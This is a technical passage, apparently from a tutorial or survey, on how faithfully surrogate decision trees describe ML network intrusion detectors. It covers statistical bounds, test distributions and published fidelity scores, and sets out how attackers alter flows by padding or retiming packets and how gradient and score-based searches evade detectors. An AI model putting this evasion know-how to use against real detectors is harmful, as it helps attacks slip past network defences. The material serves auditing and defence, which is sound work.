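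### How much a clean test can rule out

Even if the tree and the detector agree on all n test flows, the average disagreement p may be above zero. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent flows is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is about 3. If p were any larger, the test would have found at least one disagreement with more than 95 percent probability. So 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the average disagreement, and for 10,000 flows it is 0.03 percent. A single disagreement in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

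The same calculation applies within a class, with n as the number of test flows in that class. Perfect agreement on 100 flagged flows is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 3 percent on such flows, while for three Heartbleed flows the limit is 63 percent by the exact formula.

The bound assumes independent flows, but attack recordings often break that assumption because one run of one tool can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. The effective n may be closer to the number of runs than to the number of flows. The bound also fails if the test flows were used to fit or select the tree. Trustee keeps the best-scoring of many trees, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. It also adds copies of difficult flows to its pool, so a tree can be fitted on one copy and tested on another. An analyst who wants to use the bound should set test flows aside before running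 the extractor.

Above all, the bound covers only the distribution that produced the test flows. In the earlier two-feature example, where the tree tests x₁ and the detector tests x₂, a million recorded flows would show no disagreement. The resulting bound of 0.0003 percent would be correct for further flows from the same distribution, but it would not cover flows on which the two features have opposite signs.

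### Choosing the test distribution

Burger writes this dependence into his formula. For a test distribution μ, he measures disagreement as

D_μ(T, f) = E[(T(x) − f(x))²], for x drawn from μ.

When both outputs are 0 or 1, this is the probability that they differ. To show how much the choice of μ can matter, he fitted simple surrogates around 50 points near the decision boundary of a small neural network and drew test inputs from a cloud around each point. The average squared difference in predicted probability was 0.054 over the whole cloud and 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3 percent of the test inputs fell that close, so the larger error there barely affected the overall average.

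One alternative to recorded data is to draw test inputs uniformly from the whole feature space. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this test to judge how well an attacker can copy a model by querying it. They report *test error*, the share of held-out records on which the copy and the original differ, and *uniform error*, the same share for uniformly random inputs. They found 10,000 random inputs enough for a stable estimate.

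Agreement on test records can differ from agreement on uniform inputs. For a neural network trained on census data, a copy made with 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.17 percent of test records but on only 94.32 percent of uniform inputs, which is about three times as much disagreement. With 11,125 queries, agreement exceeded 99.9 percent on both. The copy was a neural network of the same design as the original, so more data could bring it arbitrarily close, which is usually not possible for a small decision tree.

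Uniform inputs are useful for testing a surrogate tree because they lack the correlations found in recorded traffic. In the two-feature example, they would immediately reveal the wrong split.

With 76 features, though, almost no uniform input resembles a flow. CICFlowMeter records the minimum, average and maximum of several quantities, including packet lengths in each direction and time gaps in each direction and overall. Three random numbers on the same scale fall in the right order one time in six. Five such groups all do so one time in 6⁵ = 7,776, so a test with 10,000 uniform inputs would contain about one that passes even this basic check. Class imbalance also returns, this time with attacks as the majority label. An autoencoder trained on harmless traffic will probably reconstruct random rows badly and flag nearly all of them. If so, a single leaf labeled "attack" would get almost perfect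 uniform fidelity.

Adding random noise to real records keeps the inputs closer to the data but can still produce impossible ones. When Burger did this with five features of a census data set, 72.9 percent of the resulting records broke a physical limit. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help (73.2 percent). Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. Both are usually zero, so symmetric noise makes each negative half the time. Flow tables also contain many features that are usually zero, such as counts of rarely used control flags, so an analyst who tests on noisy flows should discard the impossible ones before computing fidelity.

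Few uniformly sampled inputs could occur as real traffic, so high agreement on them is weak evidence of fidelity. Low agreement is still worth investigating, since it may mean that the tree splits on the wrong feature.

### Published scores for intrusion detectors

Jacobs and colleagues list a fidelity of 1.00 for one case study and 0.99 for six others. Three of the seven concern attack detection: the CICIDS2017 forest, a model that reads raw packet-header bits, and Kitsune. The others cover tasks such as recognizing devices and choosing video quality. The list mixes F₁ for labels with R² for scores. For Kitsune, 0.99 is the fidelity of the unpruned tree, while the three-leaf tree that a person would read has a fidelity of 0.94, as given above. Jacobs and colleagues also recommend using the detector's own training data for a basic analysis, but fidelity on those data may not carry over to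 new traffic.

Kumar and Thing (2024) got much lower scores with the same extractor, Trustee, in a study of how well deep-learning intrusion detectors can be explained. They applied it to Kitsune and three newer detectors, using CICIDS2017 and a recording of an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. The table gives R² from the February 2025 version of their paper, with the number of tree nodes in brackets. Each pruned tree keeps the ten largest branches, except the one for Kitsune on CICIDS2017, which keeps three.

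| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned | CICIDS2017, full tree | CICIDS2017, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 (133,377) | 0.721 (37) | 0.843 (78,819) | 0.919 (29) |
| HorusEye | −1.365 (45) | 0.000 (1) | −0.956 (20,265) | −0.018 (241) |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 (5) | 0.000 (1) | 0.929 (253) | 0.530 (25) |
| HELAD | 0.0 (26,289) | 0.0 (435) | 0.0 (19,607) | 0.0 (475) |

With only three branches kept, the Kitsune tree for Mirai has 19 nodes and an R² of 0.697.

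HorusEye's R² of −1.365 means that the tree's squared error was 2.365 times the variance of the detector's scores. Pruning that tree to a single leaf raised its R² to zero, but any constant close to the average score gets an R² of about 0. Pruning also helped Kitsune on CICIDS2017, which suggests that many of the 78,819 nodes fitted chance patterns in the sample. This supports the argument by Jacobs and colleagues that small branches are often overfitted.

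HELAD's R² values of zero are odd because its trees differ so much in size. HELAD's final score involves an exponential, so a few scores may be enormous. If so, they would dominate both sums in R², and a tree that failed to predict them would score near zero however well it predicted the rest. Kumar and Thing suggest that HorusEye is hard to copy because its autoencoder is more complex, but four detectors are too few to test this. ENIDrift's trees are small and fairly faithful on Mirai before pruning, but they split on components of a learned packet encoding, such as number 44 of 200, which have no obvious meaning to an analyst.

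The two Kitsune results for Mirai are the most informative comparison, because both teams used the same recording, extractor and measure. The recording has about 120,000 packets from before the attack and 640,000 from the attack period. Jacobs and colleagues used a subset of 150,000 benign and 150,000 malicious packets. That is more benign packets than the recording has from before the attack, so the subset must either repeat packets or include benign ones from the attack period. Kumar and Thing sampled 30 percent of the unbalanced recording, or about 228,000 packets, most of them from the attack period.

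The difference in balance alone can't explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.786. Suppose a fixed tree has an R² of 0.99 on evenly mixed packets. Changing to the recording's own mix multiplies the weight of each attack-period packet by 1.68 and that of each benign packet by 0.32. The tree's squared error can then grow at most 1.68-fold, and the variance of Kitsune's scores can shrink to no less than 0.32 of its old value. So 1 − R² can grow at most 5.3-fold, from 0.01 to about 0.05, and R² stays near 0.95 or above. The rest of the gap must have other causes. Each team fitted its own tree to its own sample, their copies of Kitsune may have differed, and repeated packets may have made the balanced test easier.

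An analyst would also learn different things from the two trees. The tree by Jacobs and colleagues splits on packet counts, and they conclude that Kitsune relies mainly on traffic volume. The most prominent features in the tree by Kumar and Thing include packet counts, but also correlations between streams of packet sizes.

Alzubi and Stahl report that their 2026 tree gave the same label as the forest on more than 99 percent of flows, but they don't break this score down by class. About 19.7 percent of the flows in their cleaned CICIDS2017 data are attacks. If their test flows had the same mix and the forest flagged a similar share, the tree matched the forest on at least 1 − 0.01/0.197, or about 95 percent, of the flagged flows. In that case, the high score can't come from agreement on benign traffic alone. The tree could still be wrong about the rarest attacks, since the forest's training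 data included only 13 cross-site scripting flows, 8 infiltration flows and one SQL injection, too few to affect the overall score.

### Same outputs, different features

All the measures so far compare outputs. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) call agreement between outputs *external fidelity*. They use *internal fidelity* for the degree to which a surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the model. A common test of internal fidelity is to rank the features by their importance to each model and measure how well the rankings match. In the two-feature example, the tree has perfect external fidelity on the data but shares no features with the detector.

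Jacobs and colleagues found a case of this in a neural network that recognizes encrypted VPN traffic from the first 784 bytes of a session. Their tree matched the network perfectly on the test data using only three of those bytes. They then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions so that, according to the tree, the network would misclassify all of them. The network's F₁ stayed at 0.955 because it could use other bytes that carried the same information. F₁ fell to 0.398 only after they altered the first 128 bytes. The three bytes were enough to reproduce the network's labels on the test data, but the network didn't depend on them alone, so an attacker would have to alter more than those three to evade it.

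Internal fidelity is harder to measure, and different measures of it can conflict. Bonasera and Carrizosa used 14 data sets to compare four methods that extract up to four rules from forests of 500 trees. The rules from one method, SIRUS, disagreed with the forests on 5.4 percent of rows, the least of the four, but shared a split with only 6.4 percent of the forests' trees. The rules from Bonasera and Carrizosa's own method disagreed on 10.7 percent of rows but shared a split with 35.5 percent of the trees. SIRUS scored slightly higher on another internal measure, overlap with the forest's most important features (0.571 against 0.546).

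For intrusion detectors, Kumar and Thing compared the features on a path through the Trustee tree with those ranked highest by SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from each feature. On the Mirai data, the average overlap was 0.381 for HorusEye and zero for ENIDrift. HorusEye had the highest overlap but the worst R². They report 0.167 for Kitsune, but the three scores they list for it (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.367. Low overlap doesn't prove that the tree is at fault, because SHAP is also an approximation and the two methods may pick out different features from a correlated group. The comparison still gives the analyst a list of features to change one at a time while watching the detector's output.

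### Fidelity to the model and to the task

Eshbaugh objects that researchers often treat fidelity to a model as if it were fidelity to the task the model performs. In his insurance example, a faithful surrogate predicted real costs poorly. His second experiment shows that a surrogate's accuracy relative to the model can change while its fidelity barely changes. He trained a neural network on California house prices, using only districts in the middle 80 percent of incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that middle range and among the richest tenth of districts, but it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately among the richest districts.

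This objection matters little for an audit, which examines the detector and not the task. It matters more if an operator plans to run the tree in place of the detector, or treats the tree's rules as facts about how attacks behave. Either use requires testing the tree against true labels.

In the same experiment, the surrogate's fidelity, measured as R² against the network, fell to 0.289 among the poorest tenth of districts. Neither model had changed, and nobody had chosen those districts to make the two disagree.

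## Defining disagreement when an attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker can look for flows on which the tree and the detector disagree, but only among flows the attacker can send. An analyst must therefore define those flows before measuring disagreement under attack. For a given flow x, the flows the attacker can send in its place form the *allowed set*, A(x). This set always includes x itself, because the attacker can leave the flow unchanged. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) uses such a set to train decision trees that resist evasion.

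### Distance budgets

The simplest allowed set contains every point within a fixed distance of x:

A(x) = {x′ in [0,1]ⁿ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i}.

The number ε is the attacker's *budget*, and the set is a box centered on x. This definition comes from image recognition, where a small change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same. It makes calculations with trees easy because each leaf also covers a box.

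The drawback is that ε has no fixed meaning in packets or bytes. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, notes that after the usual rescaling, ε = 0.05 means 5 percent of a feature's range in the training data. For a byte count with a range of about 100,000, that is about 5,000 bytes. For a flag that can only be 0 or 1, it is a change of 0.05, which no real flow can show. The range also depends on the most extreme flow in the training data. If one flow has 200,000 forward packets, ε = 0.05 lets the attacker add 10,000 packets to a flow that had 50. Li considers budgets below 0.15 plausible for most flow statistics and treats 0.30 to 0.50 as an upper bound.

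An analyst can instead define the attacker's budget in terms of quantities the sending program controls. *NOS-Gate* (2026), which describes a detector for home internet gateways, lets the attacker change packet timing within an explicit budget and keeps each packet's length between a minimum and a maximum.

### Fixed features, one-way changes and costs

Li divides features into those the attacker directly controls, such as the number of packets sent, those the attacker can only influence, such as connection rates over many flows, and those that depend on the server or the network. Of the 25 features Li kept from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 14 are directly controllable, 7 are indirectly controllable and 4 are not controllable. In Li's allowed set, the 14 directly controllable features can change by up to ε and the other 11 stay fixed.

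Many changes also go in only one direction. For example, padding can add bytes to a packet but can't remove any. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) give each feature two limits, one for how far it can fall and one for how far it can rise. A feature with limits (0, 0.1) can only rise, and one with limits (0, 0) can't change. They also include an option to allow changes only to malicious inputs, because a harmless user has no reason to seek an alert. With that option, A(x) contains only x for a harmless flow.

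Separate limits still let the attacker make every change in full at once. *TREANT* avoids this by giving each change a cost and limiting the attacker's total. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) gives an example with an input of (6, 8) and a limit of 10. Lowering the first feature by up to 1 costs 5, and raising the second by up to 1 costs 4. The attacker can make either change twice or each of them once, and so can reach (4, 8), (6, 10) or (5, 9). Reaching (4, 10) would cost 18. Any box that contains all the reachable points also contains (4, 10), so a box overstates what this attacker can do.

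### Features computed from the same packets

An attacker can't change a flow's features independently, because they all come from the same packets. Suppose a flow has ten forward packets of 60 bytes each. If the attacker pads one of them by 40 bytes, the total rises from 600 to 640, the mean from 60 to 64 and the maximum from 60 to 100, while the minimum stays at 60. A box around the original flow's feature values would also include a flow with ten packets, a total of 640 and a mean of 60, which is impossible.

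The most accurate approach is to define the changes on the packets. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out a general way to do so, which they then apply to Android malware. In the case of traffic, let z be the packets of a flow and φ the program that computes its features, so that x = φ(z). Then

A(x) = {φ(t(z)) : t is an edit the attacker can make, and t(z) still carries out the attack}.

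Pierazzi and colleagues call features *side-effect features* if they change only because the altered object has to remain valid. An attacker who pads a packet to raise the maximum length also raises the mean, which may help or hinder evasion. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) discusses an approximation that takes less work, in which related features are grouped and the dependent ones are recalculated after each change.

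An attack that appears to succeed can fail once its changes are written into real packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, altered the gaps between packets so that an autoencoder would accept attack traffic. The changes worked on the numbers in memory, but when the researchers saved the traffic as packets and read it back, the anomaly scores returned almost to their original values, because the file format rounds times to whole microseconds and timestamps have to move forward.

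### The altered flow must still be an attack

A flow can be physically possible and still be useless to the attacker. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection*, give the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. It sends a packet every 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. They consider three altered versions:

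| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | a working attack |
| 18 s | 32 s | harmless, because the server closes the connection first |
| 26 s | 24 s | impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

All three might fool a detector, but only the flow with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds belongs in A(x). Vitorino, Praça and Maia say that a realistic example needs *validity* (it obeys the rules of network traffic) and *coherence* (it keeps the characteristics of its class of attack). A program can check validity from the features alone, but coherence is harder to check because in this example it depends on how the target server is configured.

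### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

An allowed set that is too wide includes flows nobody can send. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. They discarded altered flows that broke basic rules, for example by using two protocols at once or combining TCP with a service that doesn't run on it. Up to 80.3 percent of an attack's outputs were invalid, and enforcing the rules cut the measured severity of most attacks by 52 to 99.8 percent. Their published filter doesn't compare numerical features with one another, so some of the remaining flows may also be impossible.

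A surrogate tree may look much worse than it is when measured on such flows. An analyst might then reject a useful tree, or add leaves to describe how the detector labels traffic that will never arrive. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) alter features without protocol constraints, but they present the results as a vulnerability of the model and do not claim that every altered flow could exist.

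Wide sets do have practical advantages, one of which is that they are faster to search. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that a realistic attack on a botnet detector took about eight times as long per example as a generic one. Training on the generic attack's unrealistic examples still protected that detector against the realistic attack, though the same approach brought little or no benefit for text and malware classifiers. Also, if the tree and the detector agree on every input in a set that is too wide, they agree on every input the attacker can really send.

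A set that is too narrow is more dangerous, because it can make a tree look faithful when it isn't. Suppose the analyst allows padding but forgets that the attacker can also delay packets. The two models may agree on every padded flow and disagree on delayed ones, and nothing in the result would reveal the omission. It is also easy to overlook that an attacker who can't write a server's replies can often affect their length by choosing what to request. An attacker can also spread one attack over several flows, which no allowed set for a single row of features can represent.

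Li's set is too narrow because it holds fixed the features that an attacker can influence indirectly. It is also too wide because, as Li acknowledges, it permits fractional packet counts and ignores the links between features. In a check on NSL-KDD, rounding the counts to whole numbers reduced the attacks' success by 3.6 percent at ε = 0.05 and by 22 to 26 percent at budgets of 0.15 or more. Disagreement measured over a set with both faults is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the disagreement a real attacker could cause.

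### Three measures of disagreement

Once the analyst has fixed A(x), there are three quantities to distinguish. In each, x is a flow drawn from ordinary data.

- *Average disagreement* is P[T(x) ≠ f(x)], the quantity that fidelity tests on recorded traffic estimate.
- *Disagreement under a named attack* is P[T(a(x)) ≠ f(a(x))], where a is one specific procedure that turns each flow x into a single flow a(x) in A(x).
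- *Worst-case disagreement* is P[T(x′) ≠ f(x′) for some x′ in A(x)], the share of flows that the attacker could turn into a flow on which the two models differ.

Worst-case disagreement is at least as large as the other two, because A(x) contains both x and a(x). Average disagreement can be larger or smaller than disagreement under a named attack. For example, if the models differ only on flows of 40 to 48 packets, an attack that pushes every flow past 48 packets leaves them in complete agreement. Low disagreement under one attack is therefore weak evidence of low disagreement under others. Worst-case disagreement counts how many flows are affected, unlike *maximum deviation*, which is the largest gap between the two models' outputs anywhere in a set of inputs.

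Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, define *error-region risk* as the probability that a classifier mislabels some input within a given distance of x, judged by that input's own true label. Replacing the true label with the tree's label gives the worst-case disagreement between detector and tree for that distance budget. They contrast this risk with definitions that compare the classifier's label for the altered input with the label of the original input. For a surrogate tree, the equivalent mistake would be to compare f(x′) with T(x). If an alteration made both models switch from "attack" to "harmless", the switch would then count as a disagreement even though the tree describes the detector correctly.

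The choice of which flows to count matters as much as the choice of which inputs the attacker can reach. Suppose a fifth of the flows are attacks, the attacker can alter only those flows, and the models agree on all harmless flows. If every attack flow can be altered so that the models disagree on it, worst-case disagreement is 20 percent over all flows and 100 percent over attack flows. The second figure is more useful for an audit.

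An attacker can cause disagreement without looking for it. Attackers want to evade the detector and have probably never seen the tree, but any evasion that the tree fails to predict is a disagreement, even if the attacker found it by luck. The objection that a worst case assumes an attacker who knows everything therefore has less force against worst-case disagreement. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) raise this concern in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, warning that studies often give attackers complete knowledge of the detector or unlimited attempts, and that defenders may waste resources on unrealistic threats as a result.

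### Why a small region can affect most flows

Let D be the *disagreement region*, the set of all inputs on which the tree and the detector differ. Average disagreement is the probability that x falls inside D. Worst-case disagreement is the probability that x falls close enough to D for the attacker to move it there:

P[A(x) contains a point of D].

This probability depends on where D lies and how it is shaped, as well as on how much of the data falls inside it.

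Suppose x has ten features, each independent and uniform on [0,1], and the models disagree whenever any feature lies in [0.5, 0.501]. A single feature avoids that interval with probability 0.999, so average disagreement is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. If the attacker can move every feature by up to 0.1, a feature can reach the interval from anywhere in [0.4, 0.601], which has width 0.201. Worst-case disagreement is therefore 1 − 0.799¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

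The same calculation for other regions and allowed sets gives these results:

| Where the models differ | Allowed change | Average disagreement | Worst-case disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| any feature in [0.5, 0.501] | all ten, up or down by 0.1 | 1% | 89% |
| any feature in [0.5, 0.501] | all ten, up by 0.1 only | 1% | 66% |
| any feature in [0.5, 0.501] | three features, up or down by 0.1 | 1% | 49% |
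| any feature in [0.5, 0.50001] | all ten, up or down by 0.1 | 0.01% | 89% |
| all ten features above 0.369 | all ten, up or down by 0.1 | 1% | 4% |

Making the interval a hundred times narrower reduces average disagreement a hundredfold but barely changes worst-case disagreement, because the attacker only needs to reach the interval, however narrow it is. When the disagreement is instead concentrated in one corner of the space, the attacker can't move most flows far enough to reach it, so worst-case disagreement is only 4 percent for the same 1 percent average.

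A surrogate tree tends to produce thin regions of disagreement like these. In the earlier example, the detector switches at 48 packets and the tree at 40, so they differ only in the narrow band between. Fitting the tree better narrows the band and improves fidelity on recorded traffic, but gives little protection as long as the attacker can reach any remaining band. In the earlier two-feature example, the disagreement region contained no ordinary flows, yet 30 percent of flows could reach it.

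Diochnos and colleagues prove that, with enough features, an attacker can move most inputs into a small error region by changing a small fraction of their features, however the region is arranged. They consider inputs made up of n yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely, and an attacker who can change any feature. If a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, changing about 1.17√n features is enough to move half of all inputs into the error region, and changing about 2.34√n is enough for 99 percent. With 10,000 features, that is about 117 and 234 changes. The proof uses only the size of the error region, so it applies equally to the region where any two models disagree.

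Network flows don't meet these conditions, because their features are correlated and an attacker controls only some of them. Diochnos and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover distributions of practical interest, such as images. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends such bounds to other families of distributions, but the attacker must still be able to change inputs freely enough to reach the region. The theorem rules out any general argument that 99 percent fidelity must make worst-case disagreement small, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that disagreement for a real tree.

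### A lower limit from two evasion rates

If an attack flips the detector's label much more often than the tree's, the two must disagree on many of the altered flows. Let b be the share of flows on which attack a flips the detector's label, c the share on which it flips the tree's, and d the average disagreement before the attack.

Consider a flow on which the models agree at first, the detector's label flips and the tree's does not. Then T(a(x)) = T(x) = f(x) ≠ f(a(x)), so the models disagree afterwards. To find how common such flows must be, start with the share b on which the detector flips. Remove those on which the tree flips too, which are at most c of all flows, and those on which the models disagreed at first, which are at most d. This leaves

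disagreement after the attack ≥ b − c − d.

With b = 0.80, c = 0.10 and d = 0.01, the two models disagree on at least 69 percent of the altered flows, although they agreed on 99 percent of the originals. If every a(x) lies in the allowed set, worst-case disagreement is also at least 69 percent.

With only two labels, the detector and the tree disagree after the attack exactly when one or all three of these are true: they disagreed before the attack, the attack changed the detector's label, or the attack changed the tree's label. The disagreement rate after the attack is therefore at most the sum of the rates of these three events, b + c + d, which is 91 percent in this example.

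The limit is useful only when the flip rates differ. If an attack flips each model's label on 80 percent of flows, b − c is zero, but the two sets of flipped flows may overlap on as little as 60 percent of all flows. The models would then disagree on 40 percent of the altered flows, even if they agreed on every original. An analyst should therefore compare the labels flow by flow whenever possible.

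The rates must also refer to the same flows. Many papers report an attack success rate, which Li defines as the share of *correctly labeled* flows that the model mislabels after the attack. If a detector labels 90 percent of flows correctly and the attack succeeds on 80 percent of those, we can conclude only that b is at least 0.72.

Li's experiments suggest that two similar models can often disagree on altered flows even when they agree on most unaltered ones. Li built attacks on XGBoost and tested them on LightGBM, another tree ensemble. On the RT-IoT2022 data set, the two models gave the same label to 93 percent of unaltered flows. A gradient-style attack built on XGBoost fooled LightGBM on only about 8 percent of the flows that LightGBM had labeled correctly, averaged over budgets from 0.01 to 0.50. If the attack flipped most of XGBoost's labels, as attacks often do on the model they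 target, the two models must have disagreed on a large share of the altered flows.

### Four outcomes for an altered attack

When an attacker alters an attack flow and it remains a working attack, the correct label is still "attack". The two models can then give four combinations of labels:

| Detector | Tree | What happens | What the tree tells the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | attack | the detector catches the attack | correctly, that this alteration fails |
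| harmless | harmless | the attack evades the detector | correctly, that this alteration works |
| harmless | attack | the attack evades the detector | wrongly, that the detector would raise an alert |
| attack | harmless | the detector catches the attack | wrongly, that this alteration would work |

A tree can have perfect fidelity under attack even if the detector misses every altered flow, because fidelity counts it as a success when both models classify a flow as harmless.

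When the detector classifies an attack as harmless but the tree classifies it as an attack, the tree hides the evasion. The analyst sees the attack reach a leaf that triggers an alert and has no reason to investigate. The opposite error shows the analyst a weakness that the detector doesn't have, like the three bytes in the VPN classifier that Jacobs and colleagues studied. This error is easier to correct, because the analyst can send the altered flow to the detector and see the alert. It becomes serious if the operator runs the tree in place of the detector, because the deployed system then has the weakness.

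The two models' flip rates don't determine how often each error occurs. Suppose both models initially catch every attack, and an alteration then flips the detector's verdict on 80 percent of the flows and the tree's on 10 percent. If the tree's verdict flips only on flows where the detector's does, 70 percent of the flows are hidden evasions and none are false weaknesses. If the two sets of flips don't overlap, 80 percent are hidden evasions and 10 percent are false weaknesses.

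Worst-case disagreement combines the two errors as well. An auditor who is mainly concerned about missed attacks can measure hidden evasions on their own, as the share of attack flows for which

f(x′) = 0 and T(x′) = 1 for some x′ in A(x).

The share for false weaknesses is defined the same way, with the two labels reversed. The two shares can add up to more than the worst-case disagreement, because an attacker may be able to turn the same flow into either kind of error.

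## Searching for inputs that separate the tree from the detector

Worst-case disagreement depends on flows that nobody has recorded, so an analyst has to search for them to estimate it. A search starts with a recorded flow x, tries other inputs from its allowed set A(x), and compares the two models' labels for each one. If the models label any input x′ differently, the attacker could make them disagree by changing x into x′. Anyone with both models can confirm the disagreement by running them on x′.

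Four kinds of search are useful, listed here in rough order of strength:

| Search | How it picks inputs | What it needs from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| random noise | at random from the allowed set | labels |
| evasion | to change the detector's label | scores or gradients (labels alone work, but slowly) |
| threshold crossing | to change the tree's label | labels |
| joint search | to make the two labels differ | scores or gradients (labels alone work, but slowly) |

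All four work on rows of features. After each change, the analyst has to bring the row back into A(x) by restoring the features the attacker can't change, rounding counts to whole numbers and recalculating any feature that depends on others. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found that without the recalculation, an average of 74 to 93 percent of the altered flows, depending on the method, broke an identity such as "bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration". Zaro then repeated most of the attacks with the identities enforced at every step, and they worked about as well, so the correction is worth making even when it adds some computation.

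### Random noise

The simplest search draws inputs at random from A(x). If a share r of A(x) lies in the disagreement region, k independent draws find a disagreement with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

Thin disagreement regions make r small. In the earlier ten-feature example, the models disagreed whenever a feature lay in [0.5, 0.501], and the attacker could move each feature by up to 0.1. For a flow with one feature within reach of that interval, a random draw lands in it with probability 0.001/0.2, or 0.5 percent. An attacker who knows where the interval is needs only one input, whatever the interval's width. The analyst needs about 600 random draws for a 95 percent chance of finding the disagreement, and about 60,000 if the interval is a hundred times narrower.

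Random noise also works poorly when many features have to move together. Suppose the detector's attack score is a sum in which 42 features each have weight w. An attacker who moves each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 42wε. Moving each feature by ε in a random direction typically changes the score by only √42·wε, or about 6.5wε, because most of the changes cancel.

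Zaro's results show a similar gap. One detector was a 1D-CNN, a neural network that slides small filters along the row of features. At the largest budget, it caught 96.7 percent of attack flows when each changeable feature moved by the full budget in a random direction, but 18.7 percent when a search chose the directions.

### Inputs made to evade the detector

An analyst can borrow the attacker's own methods, build inputs that evade the detector, and then check what the tree outputs for them. The best-known methods use the gradient of the detector's attack score s, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step,

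x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x)),

and PGD, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and returns to the allowed set after each one.

Random forests have no useful gradient because their scores change only in jumps. For such detectors, the analyst can use SimBA, which needs only scores. Zaro's version visits the changeable features in random order, tries moving each one up or down by ε, and keeps a change if the attack score falls. With 42 changeable features and two passes, this takes at most 168 trial inputs per flow.

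SimBA reduced the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 18.7 percent, compared with 22.0 percent for PGD, which had full access to the network. SimBA therefore isn't necessarily weaker for having less access, although Zaro ran it on a smaller sample of flows.

An input can evade the detector without making the surrogate tree disagree with it. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) compares image classifiers with compressed versions of themselves. It reports that, of the adversarial images generated for three compressed models trained on handwritten digits, an average of only 18.6 in every 10,000 made the original and compressed models disagree. A surrogate tree is a much rougher copy than a compressed network, so evasion attempts will probably produce disagreements more often. But an evasion search is not rewarded for finding disagreements, and it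 may pass over one on its way to an input that both models label harmless.

In the earlier example, the detector switches at 48 forward packets and the tree at 40. An attack that cuts a 50-packet flow to 35 packets evades the detector, but the tree also labels the shortened flow harmless. At 45 packets, the detector labels the flow harmless and the tree labels it an attack. The analyst should therefore search with small budgets as well as large ones, and run the tree on every input the search tries, including intermediate ones. Running the tree on these inputs requires no extra detector queries if the analyst keeps the detector's outputs.

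### Inputs moved across the tree's thresholds

The tree's rules are explicit predictions about the detector, and the analyst can test them one at a time. Suppose a leaf covers the box from lᵢ to uᵢ along each feature i. The closest input to x inside that box is

x′ᵢ = min(max(xᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ),

which leaves a feature alone if it is already within the leaf's limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit (or just past it, if the limit itself belongs to the neighboring leaf). The analyst computes this input for every leaf whose label differs from T(x), discards any that fall outside A(x), and queries the detector on the rest.

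The small invented tree from earlier labels a flow an attack if it has more than 40 forward packets and a mean forward packet length under 80 bytes. An attack flow with 50 packets averaging 60 bytes can avoid that label by reducing the number of packets to 40 or raising the mean length to 80. If the detector still raises an alert after either change, the analyst has found a weakness in the tree that the detector doesn't have. The analyst should also test just short of each threshold, for example at 41 packets. If the detector already labels that flow harmless, an analyst relying on the tree would miss the evasion.

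This search needs only labels and takes few queries, but it ignores any feature the tree doesn't use. In the earlier two-feature example, the tree tests x₁, the detector tests x₂, and the attacker can't lower x₁ below zero without giving up the attack. No input in the allowed set of an attack flow crosses the tree's only threshold, so the search finds nothing. An evasion search finds the disagreement once it lowers x₂ far enough. An analyst should run both searches because threshold crossing is not always stronger than evasion.

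If the detector is itself made of trees, the search can also use its thresholds. SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's range, so it can miss a narrow interval between them. Zaro therefore added a search that collects the detector's thresholds within the flow's budget, tries values just below and just above them, and keeps whichever gives the lowest attack score. An analyst comparing a surrogate tree with a random forest can combine the thresholds of both models in the same way.

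### A joint search within each leaf

The most direct search rewards disagreement itself. A tree makes this easy because its output is constant within a leaf. Let B be a leaf's box and y its label. Finding a disagreement in that leaf means finding an input x′ that lies in both B and A(x), with f(x′) ≠ y. The analyst can do this with an ordinary evasion method that never leaves the box:

- in a leaf labeled "attack", look for the *lowest* attack score the detector gives;
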